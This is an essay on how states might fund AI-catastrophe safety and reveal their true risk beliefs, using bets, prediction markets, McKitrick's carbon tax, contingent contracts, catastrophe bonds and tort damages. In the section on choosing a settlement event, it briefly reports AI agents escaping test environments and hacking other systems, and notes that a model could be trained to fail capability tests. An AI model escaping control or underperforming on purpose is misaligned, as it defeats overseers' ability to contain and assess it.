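The cancellation also defeats an obvious way to build prepaid bets into a mechanism. Suppose each state had to back its report with a loan to the safety fund, on terms that break even at the probability it reports. With ordinary interest of 20% over the term, a state that reports 7% would receive $1.29 for each dollar lent if the world survived (1.2 ÷ 0.93). State A, which believes the probability is 10%, would expect only $1.16, about four cents less than the $1.20 it needs to break even. A compulsory loan of $1.3 trillion would therefore wipe out the $50bn that A saved by reporting 7% under proportional sharing. But A could borrow the $1.3 trillion on the bond market at the ordinary rate and lend it to the fund. A would then profit from reporting 7%, because it would collect $1.29 for every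 $1.20 it owed if the world survived and owe nothing if the world ended.

### Other reasons to refuse, and to accept

Money may be worth little to someone who expects to die soon, since they may have little time to spend it. A person who thinks doom is 95% likely might also sensibly plan for the other 5%, in which the savings would be useful. Colbourn replied that he would spend the money on prevention. He thought $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027.

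This supports the bet but makes it harder to interpret. If a dollar today is worth *v* times as much to the pessimist as its cost implies, the break-even belief becomes 1 − *vR*/*m*. With *R* at 1.2 and *m* at 2, a pessimist with *v* = 2 should accept at any belief, while one with *v* = 0.5 needs a belief above 70%.

The risk of default creates a similar problem for the optimist. One commenter on the 2017 bet thought that whether both parties would remember it and bother to settle mattered more than interest rates or the end of the world. Another suspected that Yudkowsky's risk of default was related to his views. In 2030, a person who still feared AI might prefer to spend the money on fighting it. Grilo calculated that he needed only 60% of the promised sum to do better than the stock market. He trusted Colbourn partly because Colbourn's motives were altruistic.

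A pessimist can reassure the optimist by setting the repayment aside, but then the bet leaves him with no extra money to spend. To receive $10,000, he must lock up $20,000 that he could otherwise have spent, and an automated contract backed by cryptocurrency requires even more in case its price falls. Some would-be bettors suggested using a house as security, since its owner can keep living in it. Colbourn had heard that a court would probably not enforce such a contract, and he preferred to stake his reputation. Someone else suggested giving the pessimist an extra year after the deadline to earn the repayment, but this just sets a later repayment date.

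Governments are better placed in one respect, because they borrow large sums every week even though they post no collateral and no court could make them repay. A worried government could therefore raise money for safety by selling bonds, without needing an optimist to bet against.

Colbourn was also open about wanting attention. He hoped the bet would show that he was serious, and offered to bet up to $250,000. Critics replied that a bet made for publicity is a worse guide to what the bettor believes. The publicity can also be cheap. At *R* = 1.2, someone who put the risk at only 1% would lose about €7,800 on average by taking Colbourn's side of the bet with Grilo. A government or AI company that wanted to look alarmed could afford to lose that amount thousands of times.

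### Bets on events short of the catastrophe

A bet that pays out on a settlement event avoids much of this, because both sides expect to be alive to collect. In 2026 the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen proposed that pessimists bet that protective policies will be adopted, such as a federal moratorium on data centres, an American–Chinese agreement on frontier AI or a federal AI safety law. They will probably live to spend the winnings if the policy is adopted, and losing the bet matters less to them because they may not have long to spend the money.

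Suppose a pessimist thinks a moratorium has a 20% chance of passing, and that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with it and 50% without it. A dollar is then 1.8 times as valuable to him if the moratorium passes. His odds of 1 to 4 become 1.8 to 4, so he gains from the bet at any price up to 31 cents on the dollar. Someone who gives the moratorium the same chance but doesn't fear AI would pay at most 20 cents. This helps the pessimist but makes the price less useful as a forecast, as one reply to Lermen pointed out. If worried people did most of the trading, the market would overstate the chance of a moratorium, and an observer would have to know that chance independently to work out how worried they were.

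Another reply questioned Lermen's assumption about when money would be worth most. A person who wants to spend it on safety may have little use for it if excellent policy passes or if nothing comes close to passing. The money would do the most good in between, when a law narrowly fails or passes in a weak form, and it is hard to know in advance which side of a bet would pay out then. Lermen answered that he had meant money for the trader's own use. A third objection was that a $100 bet on a moratorium gives everybody on the other side $100 worth of reason to block it and ties up money that could have supported the campaign.

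One person suggested betting on harm instead, for instance that AI will cause more than 0.001 deaths per 100,000 people by 2050. With a world population of eight billion, that is only about 80 deaths, and a state could expect that many without expecting a catastrophe. The looser the link between the settlement event and the catastrophe, the less a bet can distinguish between beliefs about the catastrophe. Suppose everyone agrees that a certain kind of accident has a 60% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance otherwise. A, which puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, should put the probability of the accident at 15%. C, which puts catastrophe at 1%, should put the accident at 10.5%. Their nine-point disagreement about catastrophe shrinks to 4.5 points when they forecast the accident. If they also disagree about the link, a single forecast from each isn't enough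 to separate that disagreement from the one about catastrophe.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested trading tickets to a refuge built to survive the catastrophe, since they would keep their value if it happened. If a buyer values survival at $10 million and thinks the refuge has a 50% chance of working, a ticket is worth $500,000 at a 10% risk of catastrophe and $50,000 at a 1% risk. But a ticket is also worth $50,000 to a buyer who puts the risk at 10% and the refuge's chance of working at 5%. Refuges make more sense against a pandemic or a nuclear winter than against a hostile AI that could find them. A trader certain that no refuge would work would pay nothing for a ticket, however high the risk.

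### Interest rates as evidence of belief

Although belief cancels out when someone chooses between two loans, it should still affect how much people save in the first place. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied this idea to whole economies. In a standard model of saving, the real interest rate is roughly

impatience + annual risk of extinction + γ × growth of consumption,

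where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people grow richer. A greater danger raises the second term, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not see. AI that made everyone rich would raise the third, because people who expect to be much richer later have less need to save now. Long-term real rates were low at the time. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether disastrous or beneficial, to be likely in the next few decades.

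Yields are more useful for testing extreme beliefs than moderate ones. If investors generally thought there was a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, the ten-year rate would be about seven percentage points higher. A 10% chance spread evenly over the years to 2100 would add only 0.14 points, and a 1% chance would add about 0.01. Ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing moves yields by more than either amount in a day, so yields could not show whether investors shared A's belief or C's.

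Critics also doubt that the price would reflect the danger even if some investors recognized it. Someone who expects rates to rise can sell long-term bonds, but profits only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the gains. A few convinced people also have too little money to move the market for government debt. AI can also lower rates, since workers who fear for their jobs may save more. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that American long-term yields had fallen, on average, around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. It is impossible to tell from yields alone whether investors expected less growth, expected less danger, or were saving against greater uncertainty.

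### A market price that sets the bill

A group of states might take its probability from a prediction market instead of asking for reports. A contract in this market pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 10 cents suggests a 10% chance. The event would have to be a settlement event. Suppose each state again pays a levy of $20bn per percentage point, this time based on the market price.

Each state can now trade in the market that sets its bill. Many prediction markets rely on an automated market maker, which always offers a price and moves it after every trade. In a common design by Hanson, the market maker applies the logarithmic scoring rule, whose weight determines how much money it takes to move the price. The table assumes a weight of $1bn, a starting price of 10% that A believes is right, and no response from other traders.

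| A pushes the price to | Money A puts up | A's average loss on the trade | Levy A saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | $105m | $0.6m | $20bn |
| 5% | $693m | $21m | $100bn |
| 1% | $2.3bn | $144m | $180bn |

The loss is small because A's money buys contracts that pay out if the event does not happen, which A thinks is 90% likely. Limiting A's manipulation to one point would require the same weight as under the logarithmic scoring rule, about $16.4 trillion.

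The market adds other traders, who can profit by pushing the price back. If they restored it to 10% every day and the levy depended on the average over a year, A would have to push it down to 5% again each time. A would lose about $7.5bn on average, still far less than the $100bn it saved, but it would also have to tie up some $250bn in contracts. The traders on the other side would need about $20bn. If the levy depended on the price on one known day, A could push the price down just once, on that day.

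Research on manipulation gives some support to both sides. In a laboratory market that Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter described in 2006, some traders earned a bonus for a higher price. They tried to raise the price, but prices were as accurate as in a market without them because the other traders allowed for the bias. Hanson and Oprea later showed in a model that a manipulator can even improve accuracy. The money the manipulator is willing to lose attracts informed traders, who can correct for the manipulation if they know on average which price the manipulator wants.

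Real markets do not always correct themselves so well. Before the 2012 American election, a single trader on the exchange Intrade bet heavily on Mitt Romney and lost about $4 million, according to David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi. They could not establish the trader's motive, but manipulation was one possibility, and $4 million would be a modest price for making a presidential candidate look competitive. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi placed random bets in 817 online markets and found that the effect on prices had faded but was still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, or with an outside source of estimates, recovered better.

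A market on AI risk would have surveys of forecasters as an outside source of information. But manipulation would be harder to counter than in the laboratory, where traders knew what the manipulators wanted. When A sells, other traders cannot tell whether it wants a lower levy or has intelligence that the danger has passed. A can also affect the event itself, for example by delaying the announcement of an accident until the contract expires. Traders who correct the price earn at most what the manipulator loses, which is never more than $144m in the table, while A could gain up to $180bn.

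Film studios have posed the same problem on a small scale, because they can influence a film's box-office takings. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives, approved contracts on those takings in 2010. According to a proposed rule from the CFTC (2026), anyone with a large position who also controlled a film's marketing budget, release date or number of screens had to tell the exchange about those decisions. Studios that traded on their own films had to set up internal barriers, and staff who compiled the figures could not trade at all. An exchange could ask the same of AI companies, but it would have less success with an intelligence agency that trades through intermediaries.

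Regulators will at least know more about who is trading. According to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, a separate American rule requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, with new reporting starting on 29 January 2027.

### What American law allows

American law does not ban contracts on catastrophes as such. The CFTC approved futures on catastrophe insurance in 1992. But the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the CFTC block event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, said it was meant to stop markets that would let people "profit from devastating events". In 2011 the CFTC banned every contract that involved, related to or referred to one of these activities.

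The CFTC's approach has since loosened. In 2024 it lost a court case against the exchange Kalshi over contracts on which party would control Congress. The CFTC had argued that trading them was itself a form of gaming, but the court held that whether a contract involves gaming depends on the event it is about. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) dates the CFTC's own change of stance to after the 2024 presidential election, when its leadership changed. The CFTC dropped its appeal in the Kalshi case in 2025.

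On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule that replaces the automatic ban with a two-step test. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) explains that the CFTC first asks whether a contract involves a listed activity and, if it does, whether the contract is against the public interest. A review must begin within ten days of listing and can last up to 90 days. According to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026), a contract involves an activity only if an event in that activity determines the payout. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, in February 2027 at the earliest.

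An AI catastrophe is not on the list, but it could easily come about through something that is. The rule the CFTC proposed in June would treat a contract that could pay out because of war, terrorism or assassination as involving that activity, unless the terms excluded the possibility. A contract on whether Iran's uranium enrichment plants will still work on a given date would therefore involve war, because bombing could decide it. By the same reasoning, a contract on whether AI will kill a million people would involve terrorism, since a terrorist might use AI to do it. The exchange could rewrite the contract to cover only accidents, but a state that feared AI because terrorists might use it could then not use the contract to bet on that risk.

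The Congressional Research Service reports that, under the proposal, contracts on terrorism or war were "highly likely" to fail the second step. Contracts on unlawful activity were also likely to fail, with an exception for crime rates over a wide area and a long period, which might leave room for a contract on AI-assisted fraud. Usefulness for hedging or producing information would count in a contract's favour, while a particular risk of manipulation or insider trading would count against it, as would vague settlement terms. A contract on AI accidents that set states' bills could have all three faults.

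Lermen's policy bets are less likely to be prohibited, because legislation is not a listed activity and the proposal gave contracts on the timing or content of new laws as an example of a useful hedge for businesses.

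## Contributions that depend on later events

A bet needs someone to take the other side, and in America it may also need a regulator's consent. A group of states could avoid both requirements by making members' contributions depend on the future event, so that they owe more if the danger becomes evident. The best-developed proposal of this kind comes from climate policy, where the two camps disagreed at least as much as A and C do.

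### A carbon tax tied to a thermometer

The economist McKitrick (2007), in *Calling the Carbon Bluff*, proposed a tax on carbon dioxide emissions that would follow the temperature of the tropical troposphere, the air up to about 15 km above the tropics. He chose this region because climate models predicted that greenhouse gases would warm it sooner and faster than the surface, and that changes in the sun would not produce the same pattern. The tax in dollars per tonne would be

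20 × the average temperature anomaly over the past three years,

where the anomaly is the difference in degrees Celsius from the average for 1979–1998. Two satellite records would count equally, one from the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) and one from the company Remote Sensing Systems (RSS). In May 2007 they showed anomalies of 0.18°C and 0.29°C. The average was 0.235°C, so the tax would have started at $4.70.

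McKitrick argued that both camps should welcome this rule. Under the forecasts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the region would warm by 0.2–1.2°C a decade, which would raise the tax by $4–24 a decade and could take it above $200 by 2100. Sceptics could point out that the region had warmed by only 0.08°C in the previous decade, which would add just $1.60. If the region cooled enough, the tax would become a subsidy. Each camp would therefore expect to get the policy it thought right, and only people who did not believe what they said in public would lose. McKitrick thought the best rate was zero and expected the tax to drift towards it.

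Nobody has to report a probability under this rule, and no emitter can lower its tax by playing down the danger. Companies would still have to make honest forecasts for their own use, because someone building a pulp mill needs to know the tax ten or twenty years ahead. *An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions* includes a suggestion from McKitrick's colleague Shi-Ling Hsu for a futures market in which firms could fix their tax up to 30 years in advance. McKitrick and Elmira Aliakbari later studied certificates that would exempt the holder from the tax on one tonne in a given future year. They found that the price of these certificates would give an unbiased forecast of warming, but would be certain to reflect all the available information only if scientists largely agreed.

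### What the tax would have charged

The UAH record now runs to 2026, so we can roughly estimate the charge that half of McKitrick's index would have produced. The table uses monthly figures for the tropics from Spencer (2025), *2024 Sets New Record for Warmest Year In Satellite Era (Since 1979)*, and Spencer (2026), *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for May, 2026*.

| Period averaged | Average anomaly | Tax per tonne |
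|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.43°C | $8.70 |
| 2024 | 0.92°C | $18.40 |
| 2025 | 0.29°C | $5.80 |
| Three years to May 2026 | 0.59°C | $11.80 |

Starting from $4.70 in 2007, the IPCC's range implied a tax of $12 to $50 by 2026, and the sceptics' trend implied about $7.70. The three-year figure of $11.80 is above the sceptics' path and just below the IPCC's range. It would probably be higher with the original base period, because UAH now measures anomalies from the warmer average of 1991–2020. Both camps can still cite supporting evidence. Spencer's *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025* reports that all 39 climate models it compared showed more warming than was observed.

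The tax depends heavily on the averaging period, which McKitrick said could be anywhere from 12 to 36 months. With a 12-month average, the tax would have been $18.40 for 2024 and $5.80 for 2025, a drop of about two-thirds that did not reflect a similar drop in anyone's estimate of long-run warming. Zou, Mears and Haimberger note that El Niño and La Niña, the opposite phases of a natural swing in Pacific temperatures, dominate year-to-year temperature changes in the global lower troposphere.

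An index also depends on the people who maintain it. According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, the UAH team once corrected an error that mainly affected the tropics, which raised its global warming trend from 0.086°C to 0.12°C a decade. RSS corrected its own record in 2017, as Hausfather (2017) describes in *Major correction to satellite data shows 140% faster warming since 1998*. This raised RSS's trend since 1979 by 36%, according to IEAGHG's *New Analysis Suggests Warming Has Been Much Faster Than Previously Predicted* (2017), and left the two records further apart. Spencer (2017), in *Comments on the New RSS Lower Tropospheric Temperature Dataset*, gave the global trends as about 0.12°C a decade for UAH and 0.17°C for RSS.

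Even a routine choice, such as the base period for temperature figures, can change the tax. According to UAH's *Global Temperature Report* (2026), adopting the 1991–2020 base lowers global January figures by 0.14°C, which would cut a tax set at $20 a degree by $2.80. The unit of emissions taxed is also uncertain. McKitrick's 2007 article applies the $4.70 to a tonne of carbon equivalent, but the version that Econlib quotes applies it to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Burning a tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the tax would be about 3.7 times as high under the second reading.

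None of this would ruin anyone at $12 a tonne. When the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt objected that no temperature series was good enough to base the tax on, McKitrick replied that governments should then improve the data before imposing any climate policy. That is a fair answer for temperature, which scientists have measured by satellite since 1979, but nobody has a comparable series for the danger from AI.

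### A low start sacrifices the worried side

The economist Robert Murphy raised a more damaging objection on MasterResource, a free-market energy blog. Sceptics would accept the tax only if it started low. People who expected disaster would then demand that it jump at the first sign of warming, since otherwise it would stay too low for years. But temperatures vary naturally, so if the sceptics were right, a chance warm spell would trigger a steep and very harmful tax increase. If the people who expected disaster were right and natural cooling hid the trend for five years, the tax would stay low while the damage grew.

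McKitrick answered that averaging would smooth the noise, and that no policy can use information before it exists. In *Let policy follow science*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, he had already argued that long climate lags come from the oceans, while the tropical troposphere responds fairly quickly. He also thought investors would act on the tax they expected well before it rose.

This last argument works for a power station but is weak for a driver, who pays today's rate on today's petrol. Someone worried enough about warming to believe that the right price is $100 a tonne would also have to wait about 40 years for a $4.70 tax to reach it, even at the fastest rate of warming that McKitrick cites. His 2013 version started at about $10, which would shorten the wait by only two years.

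Murphy (2010), in *When Murphy Debates McKitrick, the Temperature Rises*, concluded that refusing McKitrick's tax would not show that someone was insincere, because the tax requires the worried side to sacrifice its view "on the front end". To illustrate this, he invented a reverse tax that would start at $100 a ton and fall whenever temperatures lagged behind the models' forecasts. A sceptic might sincerely reject that tax, just as a believer might reject McKitrick's.

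Murphy also doubted that politicians would cut the tax if temperatures fell, since they would have found uses for the money. McKitrick had specified that all the revenue should go to reducing other taxes. A safety fund could not do that, because its purpose is to spend the money. Its staff and contractors would also resist a smaller budget, however reassuring the evidence became.

### Pay now or promise to pay later

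A group of states can let each state choose between a high start and a low one, instead of making one choice for all of them. Suppose the safety fund offers every member two contracts. A state can pay $100bn now and owe nothing more, or pay nothing now and owe $2 trillion if a settlement event occurs within a fixed period. As before, the figures are illustrative. Suppose also that each state assigns the settlement event the same probability as the catastrophe (10%, 4% or 1%), and that the programme does not change the settlement event's probability.

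Ignoring interest, a state with belief *p* expects the promise to cost $2 trillion × *p*. This equals $100bn when *p* is 5%, so a state should pay now if its *p* is higher than that and promise if it is lower.

| State | Belief | Expected cost of the promise | Cost of paying now | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $200bn | $100bn | Pay now |
| B | 4% | $80bn | $100bn | Promise |
| C | 1% | $20bn | $100bn | Promise |

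If A pretended to be calm, it would swap a bill of $100bn for an expected bill of $200bn. If C pretended to be alarmed, it would pay $80bn more than it expects to owe otherwise. No state's choice affects another's terms, so the honest choice is also a dominant strategy. Each state expects to pay the lower of two linear amounts, so its expected bill is concave, as the earlier derivation for scoring rules requires.

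Two contracts show only whether a state's belief is above or below 5%. Adding a third, such as $30bn now and $1 trillion if the event occurs, would separate B from C. The third contract has the lowest expected cost for any belief between 3% and 7%. B would choose it and expect to pay $70bn, while A and C would keep their earlier choices. A longer menu would measure beliefs more precisely.

The menu raises too little cash at the start. Under the original pair of contracts, only A pays anything then, and its $100bn covers a sixth of the programme's cost. B and C promise to pay a total of $4 trillion if the event happens, and A, which puts the chance at 10%, values those promises at $400bn. A might therefore pay the programme's full $600bn cost in exchange for the right to collect on them. By its own estimate, A would then pay a net $200bn for protection worth $500bn.

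Under this arrangement, the states' gains depend heavily on whose estimate is right. If the true probability is 10%, all three gain $300bn on average. If it is 1%, C gains $30bn and A loses $510bn. Lindahl prices gave C a discount for its low estimate even if that estimate was wrong. Here, the more a state underestimates the risk, the more it owes on average. The drawback is that A would receive $4 trillion if something alarming happens.

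### Refusal as a test of bluffing

Negotiators have long used this kind of contract to test one another's claims. In *Betting on the Future*, a 1999 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, Max Bazerman and James Gillespie recommended that business people who disagree about a forecast sign a contingent contract, whose terms depend on the outcome, instead of arguing. Offering such a contract also tests honesty. A supplier who says that a machine will never break down should be happy to promise a large refund if it does, and if the supplier is reluctant, the buyer has reason to doubt the claim.

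The menu applies the same test to governments. Suppose a government publicly puts the risk at 1% but privately believes it is 10%. At 1%, the promise has an expected cost of $20bn, so the government's public position commits it to choosing the promise over the $100bn payment. At 10%, the expected cost is $200bn, so the government will want to pay the $100bn instead, and its partners will notice that this contradicts its public position.

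They should not be too sure of what they have noticed. A 4% chance of owing $2 trillion would frighten many finance ministries, and B might well pay $100bn to avoid it even though its expected cost is $80bn. A state may also distrust the people who would decide whether the event had occurred. Murphy's point about the two carbon taxes also applies, since a party can reject particular terms without having lied about its beliefs. The test works best on repeated refusals. If a state that claims to see almost no danger turns down the promise at $2 trillion, $1 trillion and $500bn, it is probably refusing for some reason other than the amount.

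### What would stand behind the promise

B and C pay nothing at first, so their choice reveals their beliefs only if they expect to pay later. If A thought that nobody could make it pay more than $1 trillion, the break-even belief would double to 10%, and A would have no reason to prefer paying now.

Full collateral is the obvious remedy, but it would require a state to lock up $2 trillion at the start to avoid paying $100bn. The promise was attractive because it let the state put off finding that $2 trillion. If the locked-up money earned one percentage point a year less than the state pays to borrow, the collateral would cost $20bn a year, or $100bn over five years. Even a state that was certain the event would never happen would then at best break even by promising. B and C would both pay now, so their choices from the menu would no longer reveal their different beliefs.

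Governments have arranged fully collateralised payments for natural disasters by having investors supply the collateral. In a catastrophe bond, investors hand over money at the start and receive interest. If a hurricane or an earthquake meets the measurements in the contract, the country keeps some or all of the money. Otherwise, the investors get it back. The World Bank has arranged many of these bonds for its members, and the table gives its figures for five disasters.

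| Disaster | Cover in place | Paid to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake, Mexico, September 2017 | $150m | $150m |
| Earthquake, Peru, May 2019 | $200m | $60m |
| Typhoon Rai, Philippines, December 2021 | $150m | $52.5m |
| Hurricane Beryl, Jamaica, July 2024 | $150m | $0 |
| Hurricane Melissa, Jamaica, October 2025 | $150m | $150m |

Jamaica's two storms show how a payout can depend on a measurement rather than on damage. Beryl damaged the island, but the storm's air pressure did not fall low enough in the specified zones, so the investors kept their money. Melissa met the conditions for the full payout of $150m, which was less than 2% of the $8.8bn in physical damage that the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank estimated.

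These bonds settle without much argument because the measurements come from weather and earthquake agencies with no money at stake, and because Jamaica cannot cause a hurricane to collect the payout. But the entire catastrophe bond market was worth only roughly $60bn in 2025, about 3% of what one state would promise under the menu.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

Pandemics are a closer analogy to AI risk, since governments influence both how an outbreak spreads and what the world learns about it. In June 2017 the World Bank sold $320m of pandemic bonds and arranged $105m of similar cover through swaps, to get money to poor countries early in an outbreak. The safer bonds paid 6.5% a year above a benchmark interest rate, and the riskier ones paid 11.1% above it.

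The first test of the terms was an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that killed more than 2,200 people between 2018 and 2020. The bonds paid nothing, because the contract required at least 20 deaths in a second country. Covid-19 met the conditions, which included that 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak and that cases were still growing. The bonds paid $195.84m, shared among 64 countries, or about $3m each. The countries learned in April 2020 that they would get the money, more than a month after the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic. The World Bank did not renew the scheme.

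The designers had good reasons for each condition. Requiring an outbreak to reach a second country and pass a growth test kept the bonds from paying out on local outbreaks, and investors would have charged more without such limits. But each safeguard against a false alarm also made payment later or less likely in a real emergency, as Murphy had found with the carbon tax.

If investors backed B's $2 trillion promise at the 6.5% interest rate that the safer pandemic bonds paid, the cover would cost B $130bn a year, more than the $100bn that would have settled its whole obligation.

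### Choosing an event for AI

A settlement event for AI must be likely enough before a catastrophe, and rare enough at other times, to be informative. Outsiders must be able to tell whether it has happened. The states that owe money or stand to receive it must not be able to cause the event, conceal it or successfully deny that it happened.

An obvious candidate for the triggering event is an incident in which an AI system escapes human control. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed such incidents, in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Outsiders learned of these incidents because the companies disclosed them. A contract that charged $2 trillion when a company disclosed such an incident would give that company's government a strong reason to keep the next one secret.

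The size of the problem depends on the chance that a hidden incident is discovered. Suppose it is 25%. A state then owes $2 trillion if its company discloses an incident and $500bn on average if it does not. To make disclosure cheaper, the group would need an extra fine of more than $6 trillion for concealment. Alternatively, it could cut the payment for disclosed incidents to $500bn. But if it cut the payment, or if it did nothing and states hid what they could, an incident would cost a state only $500bn on average. The break-even belief would then rise from 5% to 20%, and A would join B and C in promising.

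The group could reduce this problem by tying contributions to harm suffered by outsiders, who have no reason to keep quiet. The owners of a hacked system may report the break-in themselves, and nobody can easily hide a large number of deaths. But the states could still dispute the cause. If criminals use an AI system to shut down a power grid, B can blame the criminals. If an AI agent deletes a bank's records, C can blame the engineer who gave it access. With $2 trillion at stake, each state would hire experts to support its version. A hurricane contract avoids such disputes by depending only on air pressure, but it can then fail to pay out after a damaging storm, as Jamaica's did after Beryl.

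Test results are closer to air pressure, because an independent laboratory could measure them with a fixed set of tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into secure networks. The promises would fall due when any model passed. But a government could keep its most capable models away from the laboratory, and a developer could train a model to fail. Passing is also better evidence of what AI can do than of whether anyone will lose control of it. If everybody expects some model to pass within five years, a promise is just an agreement to pay within that time, so it is no evidence that whoever made it fears a catastrophe.

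The opposite concern is that a state that gains from the event has a motive to cause it. If A had taken over the other states' promises, it would receive $4 trillion when the event occurred, and its agencies could presumably arrange for an AI system to break into something for far less. Sending the money to the safety fund instead would weaken that motive but not remove it, because A wants a well-funded programme and its partners would be paying for it. The contract could exclude events that a beneficiary caused, but then every payment would have to wait for an investigation into who caused the event.

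Owing the money does give B and C a reason to regulate their own developers, even if they see little danger. C, for example, saves $20bn on average for each percentage point it takes off the event's probability. Whether a state saves money by preventing incidents or by hiding them depends on how well outsiders can observe what happens.

### Catastrophes without warning

McKitrick's tax relies on temperatures rising before the worst damage occurs. An AI catastrophe may happen without a similar early warning. If so, a menu based on a settlement event sorts states by their beliefs about that event rather than their beliefs about catastrophe.

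Suppose the event happens only if a catastrophe is coming, but some catastrophes come without it. A state that puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and expects the event to precede one catastrophe in ten gives the event a 3% chance. It will choose the promise and pay nothing now, although it is three times as worried as A. If its estimates are right and a catastrophe happens, there is a 90% chance that it happens before the state owes anything. A state that puts the chance of catastrophe at 6% and is sure the event would come first will pay $100bn. The menu therefore collects from states that expect a gradual danger and exempts states that expect a sudden one, even though the latter have the strongest reason to want the money spent early.

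The group would learn more by asking separate questions about the catastrophe and the warning, but it could check only the answer about the warning. Using a milder event that comes before nearly every catastrophe would bring back the problem with bets on accidents, because states with very different fears would give that event much the same probability.

Even a reliable warning may leave too little time. If the programme takes five years to build and the event comes two years before the catastrophe, the $2 trillion arrives too late to complete it. The group would have to build the programme first and use the promised money to repay whoever funded it. That returns to the arrangement in which A bears the cost at the start, and it creates the same incentives.

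### Punitive damages for near misses

Unlike states, companies answer to courts that can make them pay damages. But ordinary liability gives an AI developer too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that neither it nor an insurer could pay for. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes using a smaller, related harm as the settlement event. When an AI system causes such a harm, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the risk the developer took of causing the catastrophe, even though it has not happened.

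Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm, and a 2% chance of causing a related accident that does $100m of harm. The expected harm from the disaster is $1bn. A punitive award of $50bn after the accident would add the same $1bn to the developer's expected costs (2% × $50bn). The developer does not have to report a probability, and the award comes due while the developer still exists to pay it and claimants still exist to collect it.

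Trout, who prefers to charge developers an indemnity fee in advance, argues that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the American constitution's guarantee of due process. In the example, the award is 500 times the compensation for the accident, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. Trout also thinks that harms related to uninsurable disasters may be hard to find, which is the same difficulty the states have with settlement events.

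He also argues that courts would estimate the relationship case by case, erratically and without using all the available information. If the jury in the example put the chance of disaster at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the award would fall from $50bn to $5bn. Informed estimates of AI risk differ by at least a factor of ten, so each side could find respectable experts to support its figure.

Finally, Trout doubts that such damages would make developers take more care, because the signal is indirect and noisy, and developers might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. The example supports him in one respect, since a measure that halves the chance of the accident saves the developer $500m in expected punitive damages even if it doesn't make the disaster any less likely. Halving only the chance of the disaster saves the developer nothing unless the court recognises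 the measure and reduces the award.

The developer also has to be able to pay the award. A company with $10bn to lose would treat a $50bn judgment as a $10bn one, which cuts the added incentive from $1bn to $200m. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer would have to judge the risk and charge for it beforehand. But an insurer covering a $50bn award would need to know about the developer's near misses, and the threat of such awards would give the developer a strong reason not to disclose them.

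## What blocks these mechanisms between sovereign states

Most of the designs so far rely on someone who can force participants to join and to pay what they owe. A court can order an AI developer to pay damages and can seize its assets if it refuses, but no court has the same power over a government, and nobody can force a government to join.

### A treaty that any state may refuse

*A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate Agreements* (Martimort and Sand-Zantman, 2013) works out what a treaty can achieve when countries can stay out and have private information. In the model, a country that makes an effort *e* to cut pollution bears a cost of *e*²/(2θ), where θ measures how easily it can make cuts. A fraction α of the benefit stays at home and the rest spreads across the world. Only the country knows its own θ, which reflects political as well as technical costs. A country acting alone makes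 an effort of αθ, but the best effort for the world is θ.

Countries can free-ride in two ways. A member can exaggerate the cost of its cuts and do less, or a country can refuse to ratify and benefit from everyone else's work. Reducing one problem makes the other worse. To discourage members from exaggerating, the treaty must offer unattractive terms to countries that claim high costs. But countries whose costs really are high are the most tempted to stay out, and worse terms may drive them away. The best treaty therefore requires less than the ideal effort from every country except the one with the lowest costs.

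A menu of two options comes close to this optimum. Under the first, a country changes nothing and pays a fixed sum into a fund. Under the second, it pays a larger sum but receives a subsidy of 1 − α for each unit of effort, which is what that unit is worth to the rest of the world. Countries that can make cuts cheaply choose the subsidy, and the designer does not need to know in advance which ones they are. The menu also works when a large country is reluctant to act. The fixed payment falls, but the same countries still choose the subsidy.

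The table gives total welfare under the model's formulas for the two cases that Martimort and Sand-Zantman simulate, with θ spread evenly between 1 and 2.

| | 65% of the benefit stays at home | 85% stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0.658 | 0.733 |
| Menu of two options | 0.729 | 0.739 |
| Best possible treaty | 0.742 | 0.741 |
| Ideal, if nothing were private | 0.750 | 0.750 |

The paper reports totals about half this size for the menu and the best treaty. Those totals cannot be right, since they would make both worse than having no treaty. The paper also reports that using the menu instead of the best treaty loses 10.7% in the first case and under 2% in the second, but the formulas give 1.8% and 0.2%. As a share of what the best treaty adds, the loss is larger, at 16% and 22%.

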